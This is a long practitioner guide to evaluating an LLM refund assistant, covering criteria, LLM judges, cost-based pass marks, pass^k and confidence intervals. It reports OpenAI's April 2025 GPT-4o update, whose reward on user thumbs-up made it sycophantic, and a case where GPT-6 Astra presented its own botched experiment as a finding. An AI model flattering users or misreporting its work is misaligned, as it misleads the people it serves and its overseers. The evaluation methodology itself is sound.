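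Suppose the shop's team has tested 12 prompt changes. Eight raised the eval score by more than three points, and repeat contacts fell in seven of those. The other four left the score flat or lowered it, and repeat contacts fell in only one. The team might reasonably start to release prompt changes with large score gains without an A/B test, drop those that lower the score, and A/B test the rest. It should not extend the rule to a change of model, because all the evidence comes from prompt changes. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* likewise limits its rule to a class of changes that the team specifies in advance.

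At two months a test, the shop would need two years to collect those 12 results. Large companies can do it much faster. Small evals also have sampling error and LLM judges make mistakes, and this noise tends to make a real relationship look weaker than it is. A relationship that held for past changes may also stop holding once engineers start working to raise the score.

*A/B Agent* (2026) describes a system that proposes strategies for companies to try in A/B tests. A separate language model scored each proposal on correctness and four other qualities, and gave it an overall score. The overall scores had a correlation of 0.668 with the results of the online tests, which means they accounted for about 45% of the variation in those results.

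The study also reports an AUC of 0.870 for the overall score, which means that a randomly chosen strategy with a positive effect had an 87% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen one with a negative effect. The score therefore ranked about one pair in eight wrongly. That is good enough to decide what to test first, but a company that released everything with a high score would release some harmful changes. Correctness alone did slightly better than the overall score, with a correlation of 0.742. The difference may be due to chance, but teams should still look at their criteria separately, because averaging a useful criterion with several useless ones can hide its value. The study scored business proposals rather than replies to customers, so the shop can't assume these figures apply to its own evals.

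Even a carefully built eval is of little use if it doesn't predict anything people care about. Engineers can spend weeks raising the score, and still nobody will know whether to release the result.

But the outcome doesn't have to be retention or revenue. The shop owes a customer the correct refund whether or not that customer returns, and it has to keep other people's addresses private even if a leak would never affect sales. An eval that checks the payment record measures the outcome directly. Some failures are also too rare for an A/B test to detect, and too harmful for anyone to want to discover them that way. For criteria like these, the team only needs to show that its graders are accurate and its tasks realistic. The team has much more reason to check its evals against customers' behaviour for qualities such as warmth or conciseness, which the shop values mainly because it believes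 customers do.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had evals, A/B tests and expert testers in place when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that it had to withdraw within days. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

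During training, OpenAI has a model write responses to a prompt, rates them with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

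The company then reviewed the updated model in several ways:

- Its offline evals covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour.
- Its A/B tests gave the model to a small number of users and tracked ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it.
- Its expert testers, experienced model designers who spend time talking to each new model, were less sure. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.
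- Its safety evals could block a release, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.

No eval in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work had not yet become part of that process. The Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the company had not turned this requirement into a test that could stop a release.

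OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few testers' unease. It relied on the numbers, mainly because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and internal signals that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

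The A/B tests may well have measured users' preferences correctly, since people often like to hear that they are right. But training had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up, which the A/B tests also counted as a sign of success. A model that had learned to please its raters would probably do well on such a test, so the result was weak evidence that the model was good for them. The tests could also miss delayed harm, such as when someone enjoys a week of praise but later regrets the business plan it encouraged. In its first statement, quoted on its developer forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

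OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evals to its release process and improve its other evals and A/B tests. It would treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It would also give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision and send some releases first to volunteers willing to give direct feedback. OpenAI had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, but it promised to announce even small updates in future and list their known limitations.

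Giving testers' impressions more weight has a drawback, since somebody can nearly always find something slightly off in a new model. OpenAI does not say how strong an impression must be to stop a release. A product manager could ask for a day to read the transcripts that bothered the testers and try to name the fault. "It praises bad plans" is easier to act on than "it feels off", because the team can write test messages that each describe a bad plan and build a grader that checks whether the model objects.

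### What a benchmark score leaves open

Product teams choosing a model usually begin with public benchmarks, which let them compare dozens of models without running anything. OpenAI's primer calls such tests of a model's general ability frontier evals and distinguishes them from "contextual evals", which a company writes for its own product or workflow. A model that does well on frontier evals can still do badly on contextual ones.

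Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is convenient but hides differences between fields. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the index with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* separates the scores by subject. On software engineering, Astra had 164 and Fable 167, so a team buying a model to write code would have done better to ignore the overall ranking.

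The gap can be much wider when the tasks come from a real job. In November 2026 the newer Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models and four others on work that Epoch's staff do, and people graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard on any task.

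Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, though, the tested models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a model's grades of its own work may be unreliable.

Epoch had published an earlier round in October, and its methods help explain the scores. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models received 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task, with no human help.

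Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round, each with work that satisfied 65% of the items on the grading list. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have satisfied the easier items. A manager would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Someone who knew the subject would have had to catch this mistake before the rest of the report was useful.

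Hong and colleagues give several reasons why progress on benchmarks can outpace useful work. Designers often build benchmarks to distinguish new models from old ones rather than to compare models with people. They favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models with particular benchmarks in mind. Even benchmarks of paid work share some of these limits. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three that cover digital jobs other than coding. They expected progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but found the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that a model could do a whole job.

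Epoch's study is limited to a few tasks at one research organisation, whose staff set the standard. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once models master them tends to make models look less useful than they are. But this does not explain the 17-point difference between two models that faced the same standard, and that difference matters most to a team choosing between them.

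The shop can't assume that Fable 5.2 is also better for refunds, since planning experiments and calming an angry customer have little in common. It can use the index to pick three or four candidates, then run its own refund tasks on each and compare their results, price and speed. Anthropic says that teams with evals can move to a new model in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing.

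## Turning a vague aim into a testable success criterion

The shop has to write its refund tasks before it can run them on several models. It usually starts with an aim like "resolves refund requests helpfully". The ride-hailing company Lyft began testing its customer-support agent with ready-made scores for general qualities like helpfulness. Ung and Sharma (2026) recall in *Build Evals That Actually Matter* that people at Lyft neither believed the scores nor knew how to use them, and ask what an engineer is supposed to do with a helpfulness score of 0.5.

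OpenAI advises a team to write down the system's purpose in plain terms, then define what success looks like and what to avoid at each step of the workflow. The shop's purpose might be "Give customers the refund that the returns policy allows, and pass to staff whatever the policy doesn't settle." This wording rules out bending the policy to please someone, which "helpfully" did not. The steps are to find the order, verify the customer, work out what the policy allows, act on it, and explain the result.

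The examples below assume the following shop policy. The shop refunds the full price of an item that arrives damaged if the customer reports the damage within 30 days of delivery, and the customer does not have to return the item. The money goes to the original card within five working days. Staff must approve any refund above $100, and the assistant may discuss an order only with the customer who placed it.

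### Naming the qualities

Descript, which makes video-editing software, had an even vaguer aim, because much of editing is a matter of taste. Its agent, Underlord, edits a user's video in response to written requests. According to Anthropic's *Descript brings creative taste to agentic video editing with Claude*, the team judged models on three dimensions, called "Don't break things", "Do what I asked" and "Do it well". It assembled more than 100 test cases from real users' requests, emphasizing subtle and difficult edits. People graded the outputs at first, but an LLM judge now grades them using criteria the product team defined. The team still checks the judge against human graders from time to time.

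The first dimension mattered most to Descript, because users get much angrier when the agent does too much than when it misjudges their taste. A single score for editing quality would have combined the two faults. Separate scores also showed where models differed. Claude Opus 4.6 did 13–23% better than other leading models at following users' intentions, though that figure comes from a customer story promoting Anthropic's models. The tests covered single requests, and Descript is now working on measures for whole editing sessions.

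The three dimensions also suit the refund assistant. "Don't break things" would rule out making payments that the policy forbids or showing one customer's order to another. "Do what I asked" would cover the refund itself, and "Do it well" would cover the explanation and the tone. But two people could easily disagree about whether the assistant did something "well", so each dimension needs statements that a grader can mark true or false.

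### Writing statements that pass or fail

| Quality | Statement to grade | Where the grader looks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decision | The assistant paid, refused or handed over as the policy requires | Payment and case records |
| Correct amount | Any refund equals the price of the damaged item, and there is only one | Payment records |
| Privacy | The assistant verified the customer before revealing anything about the order | Transcript |
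| Accuracy | Every amount, date and promise in the reply matches the records and the policy | Reply and records |
| Clarity | The reply tells the customer the decision and what will happen next | Reply |
| Tone | The reply acknowledges the customer's problem and doesn't blame the customer for it | Reply |

Code can check the first two rows and probably the third. The others need an LLM judge or a person.

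Tone is the hardest quality to put into words. Gottlob (2026), in *AI Evals for Designers*, suggests grading about 30 real outputs by instinct, with a short note on each, and then looking for inconsistent grades. The returns manager might pass one curt refusal and fail another, and the notes might show that the second gave no reason. The manager can then write a new statement, "A refusal gives the reason", to which Gottlob would add one good and one bad example. The table is a first draft, since people revise their criteria as they read more outputs.

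Some evidence supports adding examples. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had experts write 2,593 criteria for grading long research reports, then reduced LLM judges' verdicts to pass or fail and compared them with human verdicts. Short examples inside the criteria raised agreement by one to three points out of 100. When a language model rewrote the criteria at greater length, agreement fell by about 20 points. A product manager who asks a model to expand a one-line criterion may therefore end up with a worse one.

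Criteria can also be exact but trivial. OpenAI warns that grading instructions may give too much weight to superficial items. "The reply uses the customer's first name" is easy to grade, but it doesn't belong in the eval if the shop would never change a prompt or delay a release because of it.

Anthropic recommends a separate LLM judge for each dimension, allowed to answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. Yan (2025) reports in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* never having seen a single judge work well on five to ten dimensions at once. When such a judge's verdicts differ from people's, it is hard to tell which dimension is responsible. A combined verdict on the refund assistant could leave engineers unsure whether to fix the payment step or the wording.

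The team can still combine the verdicts afterwards. Husain and Shankar suggest a "pass all" rate, the share of examples that pass every check. Even if the assistant meets each of the six criteria 95% of the time, it meets all six in only about 74% of cases (0.95^6), assuming the failures are independent. The shop may not want a slightly cold reply to count as heavily as a payment to the wrong person. Sharma and colleagues note that an overall score of 60% could mean dangerous gaps or merely a lack of polish, so they separate mandatory criteria from optional ones. The shop could make tone optional, with its own target, and the other five criteria mandatory.

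### Grading the reply and the final state

Checking the payment record reveals when an assistant has announced a refund it never made, but the record is not enough when the correct action is to change nothing.

*τ-bench* (2024) is a benchmark that simulates customer support for a shop and an airline, with written policies, a database and tools. Some of the airline tasks ask for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned only empty replies. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks. The agent with empty replies passed 38%, because doing nothing left the database in the correct state on those tasks.

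A task that calls for a refusal needs a check on the agent's reply as well as on the database. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes both checks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In its shop and airline tasks, the final database must match the expected one, and the agent must have told the customer all the essential information.

Zhu and colleagues also recommend that a check on the final state accept every result that a successful agent could produce. If the shop's policy let customers choose between a card refund and store credit, the grader would have to accept whichever the customer chose. They recommend checking unrelated records too, so that an assistant fails if it refunds the kettle correctly but cancels the customer's next order.

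### Finding realistic requests

Anthropic says 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are a good start. The shop can take them from its support inbox, after removing personal details. Real messages contain complications that few people would think to invent, such as an order number from last year or a broken kettle mentioned only in the fourth paragraph. Anthropic's separate guide, *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, also suggests including irrelevant, very long and abusive messages.

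A team with no customers yet has to write its own test messages. Husain and Shankar warn that asking a language model for "test queries" produces generic, repetitive ones. They suggest listing the ways requests differ, such as the type of problem, the customer's mood and any earlier contact, and writing roughly 20 combinations by hand. A model can then add more combinations and, as a separate step, turn each into a message. The shop might combine "damaged item", "furious" and "has written twice already". These messages can expose failures, but the team can't use them to estimate how often those failures will occur among real customers.

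When a language model played the customer in Lyft's first tests, the agent passed more than 90% of the time. But the simulated users described their problems in patient, polite and complete messages, while real users were often frustrated and unwilling to explain. Lyft trained the simulator further on real users' language and gave it roles, such as a customer who demands to speak to a human immediately. The agent's scores then fell, though Ung and Sharma don't say by how much.

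### Cases where the assistant should hold back

If every task in the shop's eval called for a refund, an assistant that refunded everyone would get a perfect score on the refund decision. Engineers trying to raise that score could, without noticing, make the assistant approve refunds more readily.

Anthropic had a similar problem with web search in its Claude app. The team wanted Claude to research thoroughly when appropriate, but not to search when it already knew the answer. If the test had contained only questions that need a search, a model that searched for everything would have passed. The team therefore included both questions that need a search, such as what the weather is, and questions Claude should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. The team revised the prompts and the eval many times to get the balance right, and still adds examples as new problems appear.

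Lyft applies the same idea within a single criterion. Its support agent should often explain how something works before passing a user to staff. The agent fails if it keeps explaining when it should hand the user over, or if it hands the user over before adequately trying to explain. Both failures could get the same low "helpfulness" score, even though they need opposite fixes.

A balanced set won't have the same mix of requests as the shop's inbox. Perhaps 90% of real requests deserve a refund, but only half the tasks do. An assistant that passes 98% of the refund tasks and 70% of the others scores 84% on the eval, but would be right about 95% of the time in real use (0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70%). The team should report the two groups' scores separately, and weight them by how often each kind of request occurs in real use before comparing the result with a pass mark.

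### Five finished tasks

Each of these tasks starts with a fresh copy of the shop's database. The general criteria for privacy, accuracy, clarity and tone apply to all five.

| Customer's message | Records | Required final state | Required in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My kettle arrived cracked. I want my money back." | $60 kettle, delivered 4 days ago | One $60 refund to the original card | The amount and when it will arrive |
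| "My kettle was cracked when it came. I forgot to tell you." | $60 kettle, delivered 3 months ago | No refund | A refusal that gives the 30-day limit as the reason |
| "The coffee machine you sent is in pieces." | $240 machine, delivered yesterday | No refund yet, and one open case for staff | That staff will decide, with no promise of money |
| "My sister's kettle came broken. Refund it to my card." | $60 kettle on the sister's account | No refund | That the sister must ask, with no details of the order |
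| "My kettle is cracked. A neighbour took the parcel in and gave it to me last week." | $60 kettle, left with a neighbour 33 days ago | No refund yet, and one open case for staff | That staff will look into it, with no promise either way |

The last task resolves an apparent conflict in Anthropic's advice. Its guide to success criteria recommends including ambiguous cases that even people would struggle to agree on. Its guide to agents says that in a good task, two experts working independently would reach the same verdict. The shop's experts might well disagree about whether delivery to a neighbour starts the 30 days, but they should agree that the policy doesn't settle it and that the assistant should pass the question on.

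### Checking the tasks before the assistant

To apply the two-expert rule, the product manager can have the returns manager and an experienced colleague separately grade a few transcripts of the same task. If one passes a reply that the other fails, the criterion is probably too vague, and an LLM judge using it will give inconsistent verdicts too. Anthropic adds that the experts should be able to pass the task themselves.

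Sometimes two different verdicts on the same output are both reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proves that forcing a rater to choose one label in such cases loses information, even if the rater makes no mistakes. The team can rewrite the criterion or accept either verdict, but shouldn't treat one expert's preference as the correct answer.

The grader must also check only what the assistant can infer from the task and the documents and tools it has. Anthropic found a task that broke this rule in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical work done through typed commands. The task told the agent to write a script without saying where to save it, but the test checked for the script in a specific location. A shop could make the same mistake if its grader expects the assistant to waive the 30-day return limit for regular customers, as the returns manager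 usually does, but the written policy doesn't mention this exception. An assistant that follows the policy would fail, and no improvement to the model would help. The shop should either add the exception to the policy or grade without it.

Anthropic recommends finding such faults early by creating a reference solution for every task, a known output that passes all the graders. In the reference for the first kettle, the assistant verifies the customer, looks up the order, refunds $60 and replies, "I'm sorry your kettle arrived cracked. I've refunded $60 to the card you paid with, and you should have it within five working days. There's no need to send the kettle back." If this reference fails, something is wrong with the task or a grader. The reference shows that the task can be solved, but graders should not require other replies to resemble it.

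It also makes sense to run an empty reply through the graders, since it should fail every task. Even established benchmarks need these checks. *J-tau* (2026) reports that τ-bench, despite revisions since its release, still contains tasks that are impossible to solve or have no single fixed answer. When a leading model fails all of many trials on a task, Anthropic first suspects that the task is flawed.

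### Pass-or-fail labels or a scale

Husain and Shankar advise against grading tone or clarity from 1 to 5, though some practitioners prefer it. People disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, and they often choose the middle to avoid a difficult decision. Yan adds that managers sometimes ask for finer scores so they can move the threshold later. In Yan's experience, none has done so, and they end up asking for a recommended threshold and a pass rate.

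Sharma and colleagues offer some support for this view. Their LLM judges marked each criterion "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied", and agreement with people had an F1 score of 0.53–0.57. The score rose to 0.72–0.76 when the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". This comparison exaggerates the difference, because random guessing would score about a half with two equally common labels and a third with three. The study also didn't test judges that had only two answers to choose from. Still, the third label added little in this study, because it didn't change the ranking of the three research agents tested.

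*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which splitting rating scales into yes-or-no criteria significantly improved agreement between raters. It also describes HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which physicians wrote 48,562 such criteria, so the method can work for large evaluations.

The argument for scales is that a pass doesn't show by how much an output passed. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) shows that scores can move a long way towards or away from the cutoff without changing any verdict, and that a third grade reveals some of these changes. If the shop's replies improved from barely polite to very polite, a pass-or-fail test of politeness would show no progress.

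Husain and Shankar also say that scales need larger samples to detect a difference. But in the statistical model used in *CalibratedRubric* (2026), an item with L ordered grades can carry up to L − 1 times as much information as a pass-or-fail item, so a team might need fewer judgements. That holds only if each grade has a distinct meaning and people apply the grades consistently, which Husain and Shankar doubt.

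Studies of numerical scales give no clear winner:

- Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. On scales of 0–1 and 0–100, the models' ratings differed from people's by an average of 0.44 points, after conversion to a seven-point scale. On two coarser scales the difference was 0.55.
- Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared six models with 12 people on three scales. Agreement was highest on 0–5 and lowest on 0–10, with 0–100 in between.
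- *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) changed only the rating scale and found that about 20% of texts moved to a different category. Detailed grading instructions didn't reduce the effect.

These three results show that an average of 4.2 means little unless the reader knows the scale, and that a team shouldn't change scales halfway through a project. They can't settle the argument between scales and pass-or-fail labels, because none of them compares the two on the same outputs.

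Pass-or-fail judges can also differ in the kinds of mistakes they make. In a second experiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave models the correct answers to difficult questions and asked whether other answers matched them. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, but the share of a judge's errors that were undeserved passes varied by up to 56 percentage points between models. So one judge might mostly approve bad refunds while another, equally accurate, mostly rejects good ones.

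Pass-or-fail statements seem better for release decisions, because the team eventually has to turn any score into a yes or no. A scale may help a team follow gradual improvement, and Anthropic's guide to success criteria uses a 1–5 scale for tone. Yan's alternative for subjective qualities is to show a grader two versions of a reply and ask which is better, with ties allowed. The shop could use this method to check whether a new prompt produces warmer replies than the old one.

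Teams also need to decide whether to give partial credit. Anthropic argues that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer, but fails to process the refund, is meaningfully better than one that fails immediately. This is true for an engineer, who has less left to fix, but the customer gets no refund either way. With separate criteria, the team can track how many the agent meets during development and count a case as a success only if it meets all the mandatory ones.

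### Deriving a pass mark from costs

Many teams set an accuracy target of 90% or 95% because it sounds high. A team that can estimate what right and wrong answers are worth can instead calculate the minimum accuracy the feature needs.

Let b be the value of a correct answer and c the cost of a wrong one, both compared with sending the case to a person. If the assistant succeeds in a share p of cases, it gains b in those and loses c in the rest. It pays for itself when

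p × b − (1 − p) × c ≥ 0

which rearranges to

p ≥ c / (b + c)

At the shop, a correct answer saves $4 of staff time. A wrong one also saves $4 but costs an average of $40 to fix, so the shop loses $36. With b = $4 and c = $36, the pass mark is 36 / 40, or 90%. At 95% the shop gains $2 per request, and at 85% it loses $2. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves an equivalent rule: a system should hand a case over when its chance of being wrong is greater than the cost of handing over divided by the cost of a wrong answer. Here that threshold is 4 / 40, or a 10% chance of being wrong, which matches the 90% pass mark.

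The result depends heavily on c, which is usually the harder number to estimate. The pass mark falls to 80% if a wrong answer costs the shop $16 and rises to 95% if it costs $76. A product manager should try a range of plausible costs before settling on a figure. The measured success rate also has sampling error, so the assistant should clear the mark by a margin.

The calculation so far assumes that staff make no mistakes. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) includes reviewers' mistakes in the cost of handing over a case. If the shop's staff get 3% of requests wrong and each mistake costs the same $40, the assistant breaks even at 87%.

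An average can also hide a group of requests that the assistant should not handle at all. Suppose it gets 97% of 80 simple requests right, but only 65% of 20 complicated ones. Its overall rate is 90.6%, just above the pass mark. The shop gains $224 on the simple requests but loses $200 on the complicated ones, for a net gain of $24. Sending the complicated requests to staff would raise that gain to $224, so it is worth applying the formula separately to each kind of request the team can recognise in advance.

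### Harms that need their own limits

The formula assigns the same cost to every wrong answer, but some of the assistant's mistakes cost more than others. In this example, two versions of the assistant each handle 94 of 100 requests correctly.

| Result | Value to the shop per request | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +$4 | 94 | 94 |
| Needless transfer to staff | −$1 | 5 | 0 |
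| Refusal of a valid refund | −$30 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment of a forbidden refund | −$50 | 0 | 4 |
| Total for 100 requests | | $341 | $116 |

Version A is worth almost three times as much, although the success rates are equal. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* points out that no single threshold can express this difference. The shop can calculate a separate threshold for each action. The assistant needs to be right at least 93% of the time (50/54) when it decides to pay, and at least 88% of the time (30/34) when it decides to refuse.

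Rare, severe harms are harder to include. If the assistant reveals one customer's address to another in one request out of 10,000, and each case costs the shop $20,000, the average cost is $2 per request, which would wipe out the gain from a 95% success rate. But the $20,000 is a guess, and an eval with 200 ordinary requests has a 98% chance of containing no such case. OpenAI advises deliberately adding rare but costly cases, inventing them if necessary. For the shop, that means adding many tasks like the one about the sister's kettle, and a rule that no trial may reveal another customer's details. If ordinary code can block such disclosures altogether, it should do so whatever the eval score.

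Graders for safety-critical requests also need a different standard. *CalibratedRubric* suggests minimising the chance that a serious violation goes undetected, though it does not test the idea. A grader that raises some false alarms about privacy wastes a few minutes of somebody's time, but that is better than missing a leak.

Some harms barely appear in the company's costs. The $30 cost of refusing a valid refund is an average over customers who complain and customers who give up. When a customer gives up, the shop saves staff time and keeps the $60 it owed. As more customers give up, c falls and lowers the pass mark, so a shop could lower its own standard by making it harder to complain. It therefore needs a limit based on what it owes customers, for example that the assistant may wrongly refuse no more than one in 100 people entitled to a refund. This limit should apply even if exceeding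 it would increase profit elsewhere.

One of Anthropic's sample criteria is that 90% of errors should cause "inconvenience, not egregious error", and the team defines both terms. Separating the two is useful, but a share of errors is a poor measure because an assistant can improve and then fail the criterion. If the assistant makes 100 errors in 10,000 requests and 10 are egregious, it passes. If engineers then fix 50 of the minor errors, 10 of the remaining 50 are egregious, and it fails. A limit on egregious errors per 10,000 requests avoids this problem.

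## Checking a pass mark when outputs vary between runs

The shop's costs put its pass mark at 90%, so the team has to find out whether the assistant succeeds at least that often. Vercel's *Agents are users, so your software needs evals* distinguishes a test, which shows whether something worked, from an eval, which shows how often it works. But "90% of the time" can mean different things:

- Over customers: of 100 customers who ask for a refund, 90 get the right result.
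- Over attempts at one request: if the team sends the message about the cracked kettle 100 times, the assistant handles it correctly 90 times.
- Over both: the team runs 50 different requests six times each, and 270 of the 300 trials succeed.

Suppose a shop can choose between two assistants that each succeed with 90% of customers. The erratic one fails 10% of the time on every kind of request. The consistent one always fails on requests involving gift vouchers, which make up 10% of the total, and always handles the rest correctly. A customer who writes again after a failure will probably get the right result from the erratic assistant, but never from the consistent one. But the shop can send voucher requests to staff, whereas it can't tell which requests the erratic assistant will get wrong.

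The shop derived its pass mark from the average gain or loss per customer, and most customers ask for a given refund only once. The success rate across customers' requests is therefore the figure to compare with the mark. The team needs repeated trials to learn which kind of assistant it has.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe repeated trials. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k trials of a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If each trial of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

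pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An eval's score is the average over its tasks. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials, which has a 42% chance of passing three in a row (0.75³). The 42% figure holds for a whole eval only if all its tasks are equally hard, as these three evals with the same average show.

| How the tasks differ | Average | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
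| Every task passes 75% of the time | 75% | 98% | 42% |
| Half always pass, half pass 50% of the time | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Three quarters always pass, a quarter never do | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Anthropic also says that by ten trials pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k falls to 0%. But in the table's second eval, pass^k never falls below 50%, because half the tasks always pass. A team can't work out pass^k from the average, so it has to run each task several times.

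*τ-bench*, which introduced pass^k, gives formulas for estimating both measures. If a task succeeds in c of n trials,

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. Suppose the assistant passes a task in four trials out of five. There are ten ways to choose three of those trials, and four of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 for this task is 40%. Simply cubing 80% would give 51%, and that shortcut is too high on average.

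In the benchmark's shop tasks, an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single trials, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight trials of a task, was about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the agent must have been quite reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, but later studies also find gaps between average success and consistency. Zhou (2026), in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, gave 16 models 100 programming problems and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. A model's average pass rate was up to 17.8 percentage points higher than the share of problems it solved every time. The two measures were closely correlated but ranked some models differently. *Towards a science of AI agent reliability* reports on agents that attempted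 each task five times, with the instructions reworded. Over 18 months, their accuracy improved substantially, but their reliability, including consistency and resistance to tool faults, improved only modestly.

pass@k suits products that need only one success, provided that somebody can recognise it. A programming tool can write five versions of a function and keep one that passes the engineer's tests. The shop's assistant could draft three replies for a member of staff to choose from, but if the staff member can't tell which refund is correct, a high pass@3 is of little use.

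Anthropic recommends pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, for agents that deal with customers, who expect reliable behaviour every time. The right k depends on the product. A café chain that reports ten broken cups a month cares about pass^10. For most of the shop's customers k is 1, so pass^k is the average success rate. A low pass^3 would still mean that two people with the same cracked kettle may get different answers, which is hard for the shop to defend if they compare them.

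### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Google published a benchmark that scores models mainly on consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related variants. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), a model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four questions correctly four times out of four, which makes 16 correct answers out of 16.

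The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the score required consistency, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% on a more lenient version that allowed failed attempts, so they could answer the questions, but not on every try.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on single tries. If its errors had been spread evenly over the questions, it would have completed about 70% of the families (0.978^16). It completed 92.4%, so its errors were concentrated in a few families. When errors cluster like this, a product team can find the few kinds of request that cause trouble and handle them differently.

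Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. If the shop's assistant judges damage from customers' photos, the team should include photos in its tasks and run each task repeatedly.

Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, so these scores don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general. Faisal reports that human raters also made mistakes, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt.

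### Whether a score meets the pass mark

Suppose the shop's team checks its 90% mark by picking 50 refund requests at random from last month and running the assistant once on each. The assistant succeeds on 45, exactly 90%. A different 50 requests might have given 42 successes, or 48. A confidence interval measures this uncertainty. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such samples.

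The Wilson interval is a standard choice for pass rates:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of requests, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 45 passes in 50, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. On the shop's figures, an assistant at 79% would lose $4.40 per request and one at 96% would gain $2.40, so the result doesn't show whether the assistant meets the mark.

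With 133 passes in 140 requests, the interval runs from about 90% to 98%, so the team has reasonable evidence that the assistant meets the mark. With a larger sample, a pass rate closer to the mark would be enough to support the same conclusion.

| Requests tested | Passes needed to show at least 90% | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 100 | 96 | 96% |
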